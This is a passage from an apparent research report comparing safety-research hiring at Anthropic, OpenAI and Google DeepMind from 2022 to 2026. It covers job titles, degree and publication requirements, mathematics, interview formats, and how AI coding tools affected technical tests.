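The two jobs had the same duties in 2024, but by 2026 the engineer's had become narrower. They no longer included developing methods for understanding models or communicating results, and engineers now had to "implement and analyze" experiments rather than "design and run" them. That change in wording doesn't prove that engineers had stopped designing experiments. Engineers also gained the duty of helping other teams use interpretability to make models safer. Pay for the two jobs, which had differed in 2024, was the same by 2026.

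The top of the engineer's salary range had risen by $40,000 and the top of the scientist's had fallen by $40,000, which made them equal. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic had decided to use one range for both jobs. The Alignment Science range that month started at the same figure but stopped at $340,000, so Anthropic wasn't using one range for all safety researchers. Advertised ranges also don't show what Anthropic paid the people it hired, so a scientist and an engineer could still have had very different salaries.

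### Research engineers who did no research

Anthropic soon dropped the requirement for research experience again. In a copy of the engineer posting that a job board dated 7 March 2026, it wanted people who were curious about interpretability, "though no research experience is required!" Anthropic still asked for five to ten or more years of experience building software, and it offered the same pay.

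The duties were now almost entirely infrastructure work. Engineers would build systems for training dictionary-learning models across thousands of chips, which Anthropic compared to training a language model from scratch. They would also maintain special software for running models, because researchers needed to change a model's internal activity while it was producing an answer. One such change is adding a "steering vector", a set of numbers that pushes the model towards a particular concept or behaviour.

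Anthropic gave two reasons for this emphasis: engineering had become a bottleneck as the research matured, and the team was now helping to check new models for safety before fixed deadlines. A tool that crashes once a week is a much bigger problem two days before a safety audit is due than it is during research.

Anthropic's stated requirements for the job were now closer to those for DeepMind's 2022 software engineer role, which required no machine learning experience, than to those for DeepMind's research engineer role. However, Anthropic still listed having "directly performed research with complex engineering challenges" as helpful.

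By August 2026 Anthropic was also advertising a separate software engineering job on the interpretability team. It was an early position in a new infrastructure group that would give researchers secure and private access to Anthropic's most advanced models without slowing their work. The team was dividing its engineering into more specialised jobs while other teams were merging their titles.

### What each side had to learn

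In April 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team published *So You Want to Work in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, a guide by Sam Zimmerman with separate advice for engineers and researchers. In the team's experience, engineers usually needed to spend time on the fundamentals of machine learning and get used to the particular difficulties of basic science. One was that many of the field's most important questions had no clear answers yet, and Anthropic wanted people who found that exciting.

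Researchers from universities tended to have little experience working with large, complicated codebases or working quickly in teams. Zimmerman told them to learn to write clean code "with reasonable performance" and to practise on established open-source projects by fixing bugs, adding features or writing tests. Many such projects mark problems suitable for newcomers as a "good first issue".

This is a much easier version of Andy Jones's pull-request test, and Zimmerman recommended it so that scientists could get feedback from more experienced programmers. The team evidently expected scientists to write code that colleagues could use, but not to be great software engineers when they applied.

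Anthropic linked to the guide in its January 2026 posting for research scientists but not in the one for research engineers, even though the guide's advice for engineers comes first. Anthropic may have thought scientists needed the advice more, or it may have simply forgotten to add the link.

### Two applicants, five postings

Two invented applicants show how these requirements worked. Maria has spent nine years building booking systems for an airline, mostly in Python, and has never done research. Tom has a PhD in physics and five papers on superconductors. He wrote all his own analysis code, but nobody else ever had to run it, and he has never worked on interpretability. Both care about AI's effects on society and work well with others.

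| Posting | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer, April 2024 | Meets the list | Lacks software engineering experience |
| Scientist, April 2024 | Lacks research record and interpretability work | Lacks interpretability work |
| Engineer, January 2026 | Lacks AI research experience | Lacks years of building software and AI research experience |
| Scientist, January 2026 | Lacks research record and interpretability work | Lacks interpretability work |
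| Engineer, March 2026 | Meets the list | Lacks years of building software |

Tom doesn't fully qualify for any of the jobs, but he is close to qualifying as a scientist. If he spent a few months of evenings working out how a small language model does simple arithmetic and wrote up his findings, he would meet the scientist requirements in either year. His modest coding skills wouldn't rule him out at first, since Anthropic required only familiarity with Python, but they might count against him later because everyone on the team wrote code.

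In January 2026, Maria lacked one thing she needed for the engineering job, and she could have gained it by helping some researchers with the software for a study. By March she no longer needed it, and the job was no harder for someone with her experience to apply for than it had been in April 2024. Becoming a scientist would have taken her much longer, because a strong research record takes years to build.

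Anthropic encouraged people to apply even if they didn't meet every qualification, so Maria might have got an interview in January and Tom might have got one at any time. But the lists show which gaps Anthropic thought worth mentioning. In both years, it was willing to hire a scientist trained in another field and an engineer who knew little about interpretability, but it never offered to teach a scientist to do research or an engineer to build software.

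### OpenAI's two company-wide lists

OpenAI separated the two jobs more sharply in its company-wide postings. Its *Research Scientist* posting, saved on 27 November 2026, listed three requirements. Applicants needed a record of new or improved ideas in machine learning, which they could show through accomplishments such as "first author publications or projects". They had to be able to "own and pursue a research agenda", choosing important problems and carrying out long projects on their own. They also had to be excited about OpenAI's approach to research.

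A copy of OpenAI's company-wide research engineer posting from the next day has the same line about excitement as the scientist posting, the same two "nice to have" lines and the same salary range, $250,000 to $445,000. The postings differ only in the other two requirements, which were strong programming skills and experience of large distributed systems for engineers, and ideas and a research agenda for scientists. OpenAI didn't explicitly require scientists to program, or engineers to have done research.

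Owning an agenda means deciding what is worth studying, as well as running the project well. A scientist might decide that the most important question is whether models hide their mistakes, spend two years on it, and abandon the first method after four months because it measures the wrong thing. An engineer might join in the fifth month to make the new method work on a model a hundred times larger. The engineer's work could easily be harder, but someone else has decided that it's worth doing.

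OpenAI's safety teams separated the two roles less clearly. The alignment team's postings for engineers didn't ask for first-author work, but from August 2024 they asked for research experience. By November 2026 the engineer's job included most of a scientist's work, but not choosing the research question. The October 2026 Safety Oversight job also included choosing the question, so it required much of what the company-wide lists asked of scientists and engineers separately.

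However, the company-wide scientist list is weak evidence of what the safety teams wanted from scientists. OpenAI considered applicants for all its research teams, and a team could have been stricter or more flexible than the list. The engineer list was nearly the same as in a copy from January 2023, so the scientist list may be just as old.

### One title for both jobs

By the end of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had both given their main alignment jobs a combined title without changing the requirements. Other teams at Anthropic did the same. An April 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Join our team* lists a "Research Scientist / Engineer, Honesty" and a "Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens". The varying order suggests that Anthropic didn't attach much meaning to which role came first.

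A job title that combined scientist and engineer didn't always mean that both had an equal chance. Anthropic used one for a job on its Societal Impacts team, which studies how the company's systems might affect society. But it asked for experience "working with Research Scientists on ambiguous AI projects", production-grade internal tools, and clean, well-documented Python that others could build on. Those requirements describe an engineer who supports scientists, and include little about a scientist's own work.

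Merging the titles could also make a job harder for specialists to get. In its combined alignment list, OpenAI asked for both research experience and strong engineering with large-scale systems, so Maria would have missed one requirement and Tom the other. Anthropic's Alignment Science requirements were less strict, but neither of them met those because neither had worked on AI research. Maria's best chances were the engineering postings on Anthropic's interpretability team, where the company had kept the scientist and engineer roles separate.

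The broadest title, "member of technical staff", removed the distinction between scientists and engineers for employees but not for applicants. In March 2026, Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, still told people with an engineering background to apply as engineers. By July, Google DeepMind's safety team also thought of its jobs as "member of technical staff", with some people having more of a "research engineer or scientist flavour".

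Shah told Wiblin that his team had a growing need for software engineering. He said it wanted more people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it", and had less need for people who wanted to find the best method and write a paper about it. Landing a safety improvement in Gemini was difficult because the model had to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as answering quickly and speaking many languages, and a change that helped with one could harm another.

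That work takes research skill as well as engineering skill. Suppose someone on the team changes Gemini's training so that it refuses fewer harmless medical questions. She needs to build a test of whether the change works, and then avoid tuning the training so closely to that test that the model does well only there. She would be doing both a scientist's and an engineer's work, whichever title she had applied under.

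## How much did degrees, publications and mathematics count?

In the companies' stated requirements, a PhD mattered a lot for research scientists and little for most engineers, and experience was nearly always accepted instead. Published papers were usually a bonus. The mathematics they named rarely went beyond what a science student learns in the first two years of university. The qualifications of the people they hired are less clear. Anthropic says about half its technical staff have PhDs, while an outside analysis of its engineers found that one in seven did.

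### What could replace a degree

In DeepMind's May 2022 hiring guide, Shah and Irving wrote that they didn't expect research engineers or software engineers to have a PhD. They would also waive the PhD for scientists with comparable research skill, but doubted they would see any such applicants.

OpenAI asked for a PhD "or equivalent experience in research" for its main alignment job from August 2024, and still did in November 2026. It named computer science, computational science, data science and cognitive science, "or similar fields". Google DeepMind's usual alternative to a PhD was "equivalent practical experience", which is easier to meet. For example, an engineer who had spent eight years training speech-recognition models for a phone company, but had never investigated an open question, would have plenty of practical experience and hardly any research experience.

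Google DeepMind's safety teams differed on whether applicants needed a PhD. In the 2025 posting for *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety / AGI Safety & Alignment*, it was only an advantage. A May 2026 copy of *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety* lists a PhD or equivalent practical experience among the requirements, along with significant experience of post-training LLMs. The strictest wording, in a July 2025 copy of *Research Scientist, Multimodal Alignment, Safety, and Fairness*, asks for a PhD in computer science or a related field, with no alternative. These differences probably came from the people who ran each team, as there's no clear trend over time.

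For engineers, the level of the degree stayed the same but the range of subjects narrowed. DeepMind's older posting for a senior alignment engineer asked for a bachelor's degree in any technical subject, and its examples included mathematics, physics and statistics. In July 2026 Google DeepMind asked for a bachelor's degree in computer science or "a related Software Engineering field", or "equivalent practical experience". A physics degree would have met the older requirement, but a physics graduate would have needed the experience to meet the newer one. The newer posting was in Google's standard format, and the line reads like Google's normal requirement for people who write software, so the change probably doesn't mean that the safety team had become less interested in physicists.

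In January 2026, Anthropic waived formal credentials in its Alignment Science posting but also required a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. By October, the company had clearer standard text for full-time jobs, which asked for a bachelor's degree "or an equivalent combination of education, training, and/or experience". Applicants could use coursework, training or professional experience to show that they knew a relevant field, so people without a degree could apply.

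Anthropic also removed a plainer statement from its careers page, "We do not require PhDs or previous ML experience". It was still there in July 2025, but a copy from 30 November 2026 has "We care about what you can do, not where you learned to do it" instead. The new sentence is friendlier but commits Anthropic to less. However, Anthropic was probably only polishing the page, since it kept the remark about colleagues who never went to college and even changed "several" of them to "plenty".

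The table lists the main statements about degrees by date. It includes a senior job at Google DeepMind, advertised in *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026).

| Date | Job | Degree | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | DeepMind, research or software engineer | No PhD expected | – |
| May 2022 | DeepMind, research scientist | PhD | Comparable research skill |
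| April 2024 | Anthropic, Alignment Science | Credentials waived | – |
| August 2024 to November 2026 | OpenAI, Alignment | PhD | Equivalent experience in research |
| July 2025 | Google DeepMind, multimodal safety scientist | PhD | No alternative given |
| January 2026 | Anthropic, Alignment Science | Credentials waived, but bachelor's required | Equivalent experience |
| June 2026 | OpenAI, Alignment Science | No line on degrees | – |
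| June 2026 | Google DeepMind, senior staff scientist | PhD | Equivalent practical experience |
| July 2026 | Google DeepMind, AGI Safety and Alignment | Bachelor's | Equivalent practical experience |

OpenAI asked for a PhD or its equivalent in one of the two alignment postings it listed in 2026 but didn't mention education in the other, although both covered research engineers and research scientists. The line about the PhD dates from 2024 and the other posting was newly written, so OpenAI may have stopped caring about the degree without correcting the older text.

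### First-author papers, any papers, or no papers

In machine learning, the first author of a paper usually did most of the work. A paper with twelve authors shows that the project succeeded, but an employer can't tell from it what the seventh author did. A first-author paper is therefore much better evidence that someone can carry out research.

No surviving safety posting from the three companies seems to have required a publication. The closest to a requirement was in OpenAI's company-wide advertisement for research scientists, which gave "first author publications or projects" as an example of a good record, so a project could take the place of a paper.

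Some Google DeepMind teams did require publications. For the multimodal job, Google DeepMind wanted a "strong publication record in top machine learning conferences". In a December 2024 copy of a posting for a scientist working on ethics, it asked for "high-impact research publications" on AI, ethics and society. Neither job was close to the AGI safety team's work. Ethicists can't easily show their ability with a working program, so it makes sense that their publications counted for more.

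The senior staff job had a much lower requirement. Google DeepMind asked for "one or more scientific publications" in machine learning conferences or journals and didn't mention author order, so the seventh author of that twelve-author paper would have qualified. This was a strangely low requirement for a job that also required six years' experience and paid up to $365,000 before bonus and equity. Google DeepMind probably included it because recruiters can check it quickly.

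More often, papers were a bonus. Anthropic said strong Alignment Science candidates might have "experience authoring research papers in machine learning, NLP [natural language processing], or AI safety". Google DeepMind treated a publication record as an advantage for its Gemini Safety scientists and for scientists on its AGI safety team.

In its 2026 Alignment Science posting, OpenAI mentioned publishing only as part of the job. The researcher would "produce externally publishable research" when the results were good enough. OpenAI did not list past publications among the qualifications, though it did ask for experience in areas such as reinforcement learning or model evaluation. It apparently thought it could judge research ability in other ways.

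Anthropic was the most explicit about accepting other kinds of evidence. Its careers page told applicants to put independent research, a blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumés. In July 2025 it introduced this advice with the words "We value direct evidence of ability". A good blog post can be better evidence than a minor co-author credit on a paper. If an applicant tests whether a published method for detecting lies still works when the model is joking, finds that it fails, and posts the code, anyone at Anthropic can read her reasoning and rerun the experiment.

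This advice applied to the whole company, and Anthropic didn't say how much weight its safety teams gave a blog post compared with a paper.

### The fellowship without credentials

The clearest waiver of credentials is in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month paid placement in which fellows do safety research with company mentors. Anthropic told applicants, "You don't need a PhD, prior ML experience, or published papers." It had taken fellows from physics, mathematics, cybersecurity and other quantitative fields. However, in January 2026 it required fluent Python and looked for a strong technical background. The waiver still applied to the group starting in January 2027, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice for engineering students.

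The waiver mattered for permanent jobs too, because more than 35% of past fellows later joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety. This is better evidence than an ordinary job posting, since Anthropic had seen the fellows do research before it decided whom to keep. But the figure doesn't show how many of these hires had no PhD. If most fellows were doctoral students, Anthropic could have waived the degree sincerely and still hired mainly people who had a PhD or were about to get one.

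Anthropic didn't extend the waiver to every fellowship. In October 2026, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* required applicants to have a finished or nearly finished PhD in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law, or equivalent research experience. Fellows would test and improve Claude's reasoning in their fields. A philosopher, for example, might write hard ethical cases that call for judgement.

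This isn't quite a safety research job. Anthropic can find out within an hour whether a programmer's code works, but testing a philosopher's judgement about a hard case would take much longer, and the interviewer might not be able to tell whether it was any good. A doctorate is a rough substitute for that test. The PhD may also have mattered more here because the fellows were supposed to bring knowledge that Anthropic's own researchers lacked.

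### How much mathematics?

The most specific mathematical requirement is in an April 2024 copy of Anthropic's *Resident* listing, which required "a strong understanding of python, linear algebra, and calculus". The residency was a placement of 6 to 12 months for people who wanted to move into machine learning from other fields. Applicants also needed significant experience in research or software engineering, and had to know the basic ideas of deep learning well enough to program them. Expertise in another technical field, such as published results, was a bonus.

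Andy Jones of Anthropic had named nearly the same groundwork for retraining in the comments on *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*: multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability. He wouldn't predict how long people without it would need, because he thought people differ more in how easily they learn mathematics than in how easily they learn machine learning.

A small calculation uses all three of Jones's subjects. Suppose a researcher is training a probe to estimate whether a model is lying. The probe reads two numbers from the model's internal activity, here 2 and 1, and multiplies each by a weight. The weights start at 0.5 and −1:

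score = (0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 1) = 0

That is linear algebra, although a real probe would use thousands of numbers. The next step is probability, where the formula 1 / (1 + e^−score) converts a score of 0 into a 50% chance that the model is lying.

In this example the model really was lying, so the estimate should have been higher. Calculus gives the direction in which to change the weights. With the usual measure of error, the researcher multiplies the shortfall (1 − 0.5) by each of the two numbers, which gives 1 and 0.5, and then adds a small fraction of the results to the weights. If the fraction is a tenth, the weights become 0.6 and −0.95:

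score = (0.6 × 2) + (−0.95 × 1) = 0.25

The estimate rises to 56%. PyTorch does all this automatically, millions of times if necessary, but the researcher still has to understand it, for instance to see why the weights barely move once the estimates are nearly right.

DeepMind seems to have expected about the same level from engineers. It asked its senior alignment engineer for the "background knowledge of mathematics and machine learning concepts needed to understand research papers". Anthropic's Alignment Science posting and OpenAI's main alignment posting had no line on mathematics, but applicants may still have needed it. DeepMind tested research engineer applicants on mathematics and statistics in a separate interview, and according to Rohin Shah's reply to an applicant in the comments on Shah and Irving's guide, they might have to derive some results on the spot.

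In its 2026 Alignment Science posting, OpenAI instead asked for "mathematical rigor" and "quantitative taste", which are habits of mind more than subjects. A rigorous researcher who sees a model's honesty score rise from 71% to 74% would ask how many questions were in the test, because chance could easily produce a three-point gap with 200 questions but almost certainly not with 20,000.

OpenAI also wanted a strong record of solving technical problems, "such as competitive programming, math contests, systems work", though other rigorous projects counted too. Contests are an odd thing to look for, because their problems have known answers that contestants usually have a few hours to find, which is often not true of alignment research. But a contest result is quick to check and hard to fake, and it doesn't depend on having attended a famous university or worked with a well-connected supervisor.

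### Did anyone ask for theorems?

Theoretical mathematics is a different skill from these. A theorist might try to prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest AI can always win a debate against a dishonest one, however long the argument gets. Running a thousand debates wouldn't settle this, because the dishonest AI might win the next one.

None of the surviving safety postings seems to have required this kind of work. DeepMind came nearest in its older posting for alignment scientists, where it listed "empirical, conceptual, or theoretical research" among the duties and "foundations of agent models" among the subjects that safety research drew on. A PhD in mathematics was an advantage, but so was one in machine learning, computer science, statistics, computational neuroscience or physics. DeepMind listed the same six subjects in its posting for machine learning scientists on the Scalable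 Alignment Team, so the list doesn't suggest that the Alignment Team especially wanted mathematicians.

The word "theoretical" also appears in Google DeepMind's posting for *Research Scientist, Frontier AI Safety and Responsibility*. The company wanted "deep theoretical knowledge" and a scientist who would keep up with theoretical research in machine learning and AI safety, which means reading theory but not necessarily producing it. It also asked for strong engineering skills and experience implementing machine learning algorithms.

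DeepMind's written requirement for alignment scientists was a technical PhD or equivalent, so a pure mathematician with ten published theorems and no code could have met it. She would have found the team's coding interview much harder. She would not have met some of the written requirements for the main alignment jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Half with PhDs, or one in seven?

Of the three companies, only Anthropic seems to have published figures on its employees' degrees. The earliest are from Jones, who surveyed the technical staff, then 24 people, and reported the results in the comments on *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*. Twelve had PhDs: nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. Computer science graduates were the largest group among the other twelve. One person had a GED, an American certificate for people who didn't finish high school. Jones warned that Anthropic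 was unusual and that the results wouldn't apply well to the rest of the field.

The later figures are vaguer. In July 2025 Anthropic wrote that about half of its technical staff had "a PhD of some sort" and about half had prior experience in machine learning, and it gave the same proportions in November 2026. The two halves may not be all the same people, since a physicist, for example, could have a PhD but no machine learning experience.

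An analysis of LinkedIn profiles from June 2026 gives a very different picture. SuanNi's *Anthropic’s Talent Profile* attributes it to Seb, the talent lead at Fonzi AI. He collected 5,306 profiles that named Anthropic as the current employer and kept the 1,680 in engineering positions, according to Machine Heart's *Anthropic’s Hiring Secret*. Only 13.7% of these engineers had a PhD. They had worked for a median of 12.2 years before joining, with the middle half between 8.8 and 16.5 years.

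The two PhD figures could both be right if they describe different groups. Anthropic counts all "technical staff", which includes researchers. Seb counted engineers, so he probably left out many of the people most likely to have a PhD. His sample can't show how many researchers have one, although Machine Heart presents the result under the heading "PhD myth debunked".

This explanation needs a lot of researchers, though. Of the 1,680 engineers, about 230 had PhDs. Even if every other technical employee had one, Anthropic would have needed about 1,220 more of them to reach half:

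(230 + 1,220) / (1,680 + 1,220) = 50%

If only three-quarters of the others had PhDs, it would have needed 2,440. The 3,626 profiles Seb set aside could have included that many, but they must also have included Anthropic's salespeople, lawyers and recruiters.

Other explanations probably account for part of the gap. Some people leave degrees off LinkedIn. Anthropic may also have kept repeating an old figure. The share of PhDs was exactly half in Jones's survey of 24 people, and Anthropic's careers page still gave it as "about half" in November 2026, after the company had hired hundreds of experienced engineers. Machine Heart reports that 53% of the engineers in the sample had joined within the past year. The share could have stayed the same through that much hiring, but it seems more likely that Anthropic didn't update the page.

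About 80% of the engineers in the analysis had the title "member of technical staff", which Anthropic also gives to researchers, and neither Machine Heart nor AI Engineering's *What Types of Engineers Anthropic Hires* explains how Seb separated engineers from researchers. AI Engineering also places OpenAI and DeepMind fifth and sixth among the engineers' previous employers, with about 94 engineers between them, but its own list has Stripe fifth with 124. The broad pattern is probably right, but the exact figures are less reliable.

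Neither PhD figure separates out the safety teams, whose share could differ greatly from the company-wide average. Suppose 150 of 3,000 technical employees work on safety. If 90% of those 150 had PhDs instead of 10%, the share among all 3,000 would rise by only four percentage points. The only team-level evidence is informal. In July 2023, most members of Anthropic's interpretability team had previously worked in other fields, such as physics, neuroscience and software engineering, but this doesn't show how many had doctorates.

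### Experience counted for more among engineers

Of the 1,680 Anthropic engineers in Seb's sample, only 50 (3%) had less than three years' experience, while 86% had no PhD. This doesn't prove that inexperienced applicants did worse, because nobody outside the company knows how many applied.

In Anthropic's own study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of technical hiring. That share fell from 27% to 9%, according to figures from the full study quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). Wilmers and colleagues also found that hiring managers were putting more emphasis on autonomy and judgement, relative to expertise in a technical field. A PhD takes years of independent work as well as specialist knowledge, so it's hard to say whether this shift made the degree more or less useful.

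The young engineers who did get in often had other impressive credentials. Machine Heart reports that half of the 172 with less than six years' experience had held internships at places such as Google, Meta or leading trading firms. Another 9% had come from quantitative finance, and 6%, or about ten people, had taken part in alignment fellowships or similar programmes. Some had done very well in programming contests, though Anthropic's safety postings didn't mention such contests. Machine Heart describes the "typical" young recruit as an MIT graduate with a silver medal from the international programming olympiad and a contest rating that very few programmers reach. AI Engineering, much more plausibly, calls this the "most striking" profile.

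No comparable figures seem to exist for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The *Anthropic Talent Report*, a recruiter's map of potential hires, includes people from DeepMind, but only those who looked like good candidates for Anthropic, so it can't be used to describe DeepMind's staff as a whole. The best evidence for DeepMind's safety teams is still the 2022 remark that scientists without PhDs were welcome in theory. There is no similar remark about OpenAI's safety teams, and an outsider can't tell how often "equivalent experience in research" got anyone a job there.

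## How were the skills tested, and what did coding agents change?

All three companies tested programming, and in 2022 DeepMind did so even for safety researchers whose work was mostly conceptual. By 2026 AI could pass many of the older tests, and the companies reacted differently. Google DeepMind's safety team let applicants use coding agents without limit in engineering interviews. Anthropic banned AI from live interviews unless the company said otherwise. OpenAI's public interview guide had no rule on using AI.

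### What DeepMind tested in 2022

DeepMind's safety teams used the company's standard hiring process in 2022. The best account of it is in the comments under that year's hiring guide, where applicants described the stages they had reached and Rohin Shah answered questions. One applicant for a research scientist job had been offered two 30-minute introductory interviews. Another, applying as a research engineer, listed technical interviews on mathematics and statistics, machine learning, and computer science.

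Shah called the first two mostly factual or theoretical, with some derivations. An interviewer might ask, for instance, why averaging 100 noisy measurements makes the typical error ten times smaller. If the measurements are independent and each has variance σ², then

variance of the average = σ² / 100

The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it falls from σ to σ/10. Someone who has only memorised the rule can answer this too, but someone who can derive it is more likely to notice when it doesn't apply, such as when all 100 measurements came from slight variations on the same question.

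Shah added that he probably knew less about this stage than the recruiters did, because it was the same across DeepMind. The topics are therefore weak evidence of what the safety teams wanted.

Shah was more specific about the coding interview for the Alignment Team's research scientists. He said there wasn't "a set bar" and that excellent conceptual reasoning could make up for a weak performance. He was speaking hypothetically and didn't say that DeepMind had ever hired anyone on that basis. Applicants could show this kind of reasoning when answering the open-ended questions about future AI, such as the one on gradient hacking.

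One applicant, halfway through a six-month grant to move from general machine learning into safety, asked whether to apply immediately or wait. Shah recommended applying immediately but asking for interviews three months later, because the work planned for those months would help in the interviews.

### Blunt notes and unlimited agents in 2026

The table combines those comments with the safety team's description of its process in July 2026. The 2022 column draws on several jobs, so no single applicant necessarily went through all of it.

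| Stage | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Questions about motivation and research interests | CV, plus a paragraph on fit and a paragraph on motivation |
| First interviews | Two introductory conversations | One short screening interview |
| Main interviews | Mathematics and statistics, machine learning, coding, open-ended questions | About four, "on a range of topics" |
| AI in engineering interviews | No rule mentioned | Unlimited use of agents |
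| Final stage | Not described | Interviews to match people with teams |

The team wrote that the screening interview was "deliberately not something that rewards loads of practice" and contained "no leetcode". LeetCode is a website of short programming puzzles that many people use to prepare for interviews. A typical puzzle is to find which two numbers in a list add up to 100, without comparing every pair. The trick is to go through the list once and store each number, so that when the program reaches 37, it only has to check whether 63 is already stored.

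Someone who has practised on hundreds of these puzzles will recognise most of the tricks, so the puzzles partly measure how much free time applicants had to practise. A coding agent can solve this one in seconds.

The team expected most people who chose not to use agents to fail the engineering interviews. It didn't explain why, but the most likely reason is that the tasks were too large to finish by hand in the time available. For example, an applicant who spent 40 minutes typing the routine parts of an experiment, which an agent could write in three, might run out of time before reaching the part the interviewer wanted to see. The team didn't say how it marked people who did use agents, or whether any of the four interviews still covered mathematics.

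Google has been clearer about how it grades candidates in a separate pilot for software engineers. Entrepreneur's *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews* describes an internal document seen by Business Insider. From the second half of 2026, some candidates would use an AI assistant in one interview to find bugs in an existing codebase and make it run faster. Interviewers would grade "prompt engineering, output validation, and debugging skills". The assistant is Google's Gemini, according to Northeastern University's *Google’s AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026). The safety team went further and allowed agents in every engineering interview.

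The team was much less keen on AI in the application itself. It asked for "simple blunt language" in the note and promised that a real person would read it. In August, Bloomberg reported that the team had also given candidates a special form. Deccan Chronicle carried the story as *Google’s AI Team Tells Job Seekers Its HR Filters Are Unreliable* (2026), which quoted the accompanying document's warning of "a non-trivial probability your CV will be screened out incorrectly" by the application system.

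According to a Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *谷歌推销AI筛简历，内部团队先“造反”* (2026), a company spokesperson denied that the system wrongly rejected people and said the form only sent applications directly to the hiring team, bypassing recruiters. The form also included a warning that its human readers were tired of identical answers written by LLMs.

These two attitudes to AI are consistent. An engineer will have an agent at work, so it makes sense to watch her use one. But the note is supposed to show why she wants the job, and an LLM can write a convincing reason for anyone. The form may also have mattered to applicants who didn't meet Google's official minimum, because someone on the team would at least see their CVs.

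### Python, five rounds and a partial ban at Anthropic

Anthropic held its Alignment Science interviews in Python. For technical jobs in general, it used Colab and CodeSignal, two tools for writing and running code in a browser. Candidates could look things up, but Anthropic advised them on its careers page in November 2026 to know basic syntax and the standard libraries so that they didn't run out of time. This kind of interview tests fluency as well as problem-solving, so a physicist who usually writes in another language could know how to solve the problem and still do badly.

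Anthropic put candidates through up to five rounds of interviews and tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, which cites Bloomberg Businessweek. One was a "culture interview" about the candidate's values, worldview and response to ethical dilemmas. Anthropic also expected candidates to think critically about the company. Interviewers reportedly tested whether candidates were joining for the mission or for the money. This seems to be the closest Anthropic came to testing the line "care about the impacts of AI" in its postings.

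Anthropic's rules on AI changed in 2025. In February, applicants had to agree not to use an AI assistant in their applications. 404 Media's *AI Company Asks Job Applicants Not to Use AI in Job Applications* found that the rule applied to both engineering and marketing applicants. Fortune (2025) reported in May that Anthropic wanted to judge applicants' "non-AI-assisted communication skills".

By 10 July Anthropic had replaced the ban with different rules for each stage of hiring, set out in *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025). Applicants had to write the first draft of a résumé or answer themselves, but could then ask Claude to improve it. They could also use Claude to prepare for interviews. They had to complete take-home tests and live interviews without AI unless Anthropic said otherwise. Fortune covered this as a change of policy, which it was for written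 applications, but Anthropic still barred AI from most of its skills tests.

In the same guidance, Anthropic said it used Claude to create job descriptions and develop interview questions, but not to make hiring decisions. Claude may therefore have worded some of the requirements in Anthropic's later postings, which is another reason not to put too much weight on a single phrase.

### The take-home test that Claude kept passing

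One team at Anthropic did allow AI, and its experience is the best public evidence of what happens to a test when models improve. The team makes models run faster on their chips, which isn't safety research, but it wanted the kind of deep engineering skill that Andy Jones had asked for in 2021. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026), Hume described how he wrote a take-home test for the team and then had to replace it twice.

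Candidates received a slow program for a simulated chip and had four hours to make it as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people completed the test, and Anthropic hired dozens of them. Hume found it especially useful for assessing people whose résumés showed little experience. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree, and he was confident in hiring them because of their scores.

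By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone. Hume found where that model began to struggle and started a second version of the test from there. He also cut the time limit from four hours to two, mainly because four-hour tests were hard to schedule.

The second version of the test lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped at an apparent limit of the chip's memory, which most people also took to be real. When Hume told it what speed was possible, it found a way around the limit, and after two hours it had matched the best human score. The person who set that score had also used Claude heavily.

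Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. He objected that a ban would be hard to enforce, and that if people were still vital to the team's work, they should be able to stand out with the tools they would use on the job. Others suggested asking candidates to do much better than Claude could alone. But people spent about half of the two hours reading the problem, while Claude was solving it. Hume feared that a candidate's best strategy would be "sitting back and watching".

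In any interview that allows agents, including Google DeepMind's, the interviewer learns very little about the applicant if the agent can do the whole task.

Hume first tried a harder problem from his own work, but Claude solved that too, probably because many engineers had written about similar ones. He finally chose puzzles that had to be solved with a tiny instruction set unlike anything in ordinary programming. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the first one he gave it, and early scores matched the quality of candidates' past work. However, the puzzles resembled the job much less than the original test had. Hume wondered how long they would last, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

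Anthropic's live interview questions were also vulnerable to AI. In 2023 Hume wrote one meant to require more problem-solving than knowledge. Two successive Claude models solved its two parts, but Anthropic kept using it because its other live questions were no more resistant. Under the July 2025 rules, these questions could still work only if candidates followed the ban on AI.

In October 2026 another hiring manager at Anthropic stopped giving coding interviews altogether. Rieseberg (2026), in *Hunger beats tenure*, wrote that small coding challenges had been a "weak but useful predictor" of success on his teams but no longer were, because the people who achieved most did so regardless of their skill at such tests. Rieseberg has led engineering on products such as the Claude Code desktop app, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews* (2026). His decision applied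 to his own teams, and a month later Anthropic still told technical applicants on its careers page to expect live coding.

Rieseberg is optimistic about junior engineers because he has seen relative newcomers with AI overtake better and more experienced programmers. That may be true of people who already have a job, but losing a test like Hume's could make things harder for applicants, since it had let new graduates prove themselves without a long CV. Anthropic's figures show a falling share of junior technical hires, which fits this worry, although many other things could explain the fall.

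### OpenAI's interviews

OpenAI's *Interview guide* describes the hiring process for the whole company. After a résumé review and introductory calls, candidates take one or more skills assessments. These vary by team and can include a take-home project, a technical test or pair coding with an interviewer. The last stage is four to six hours of interviews with four to six people.

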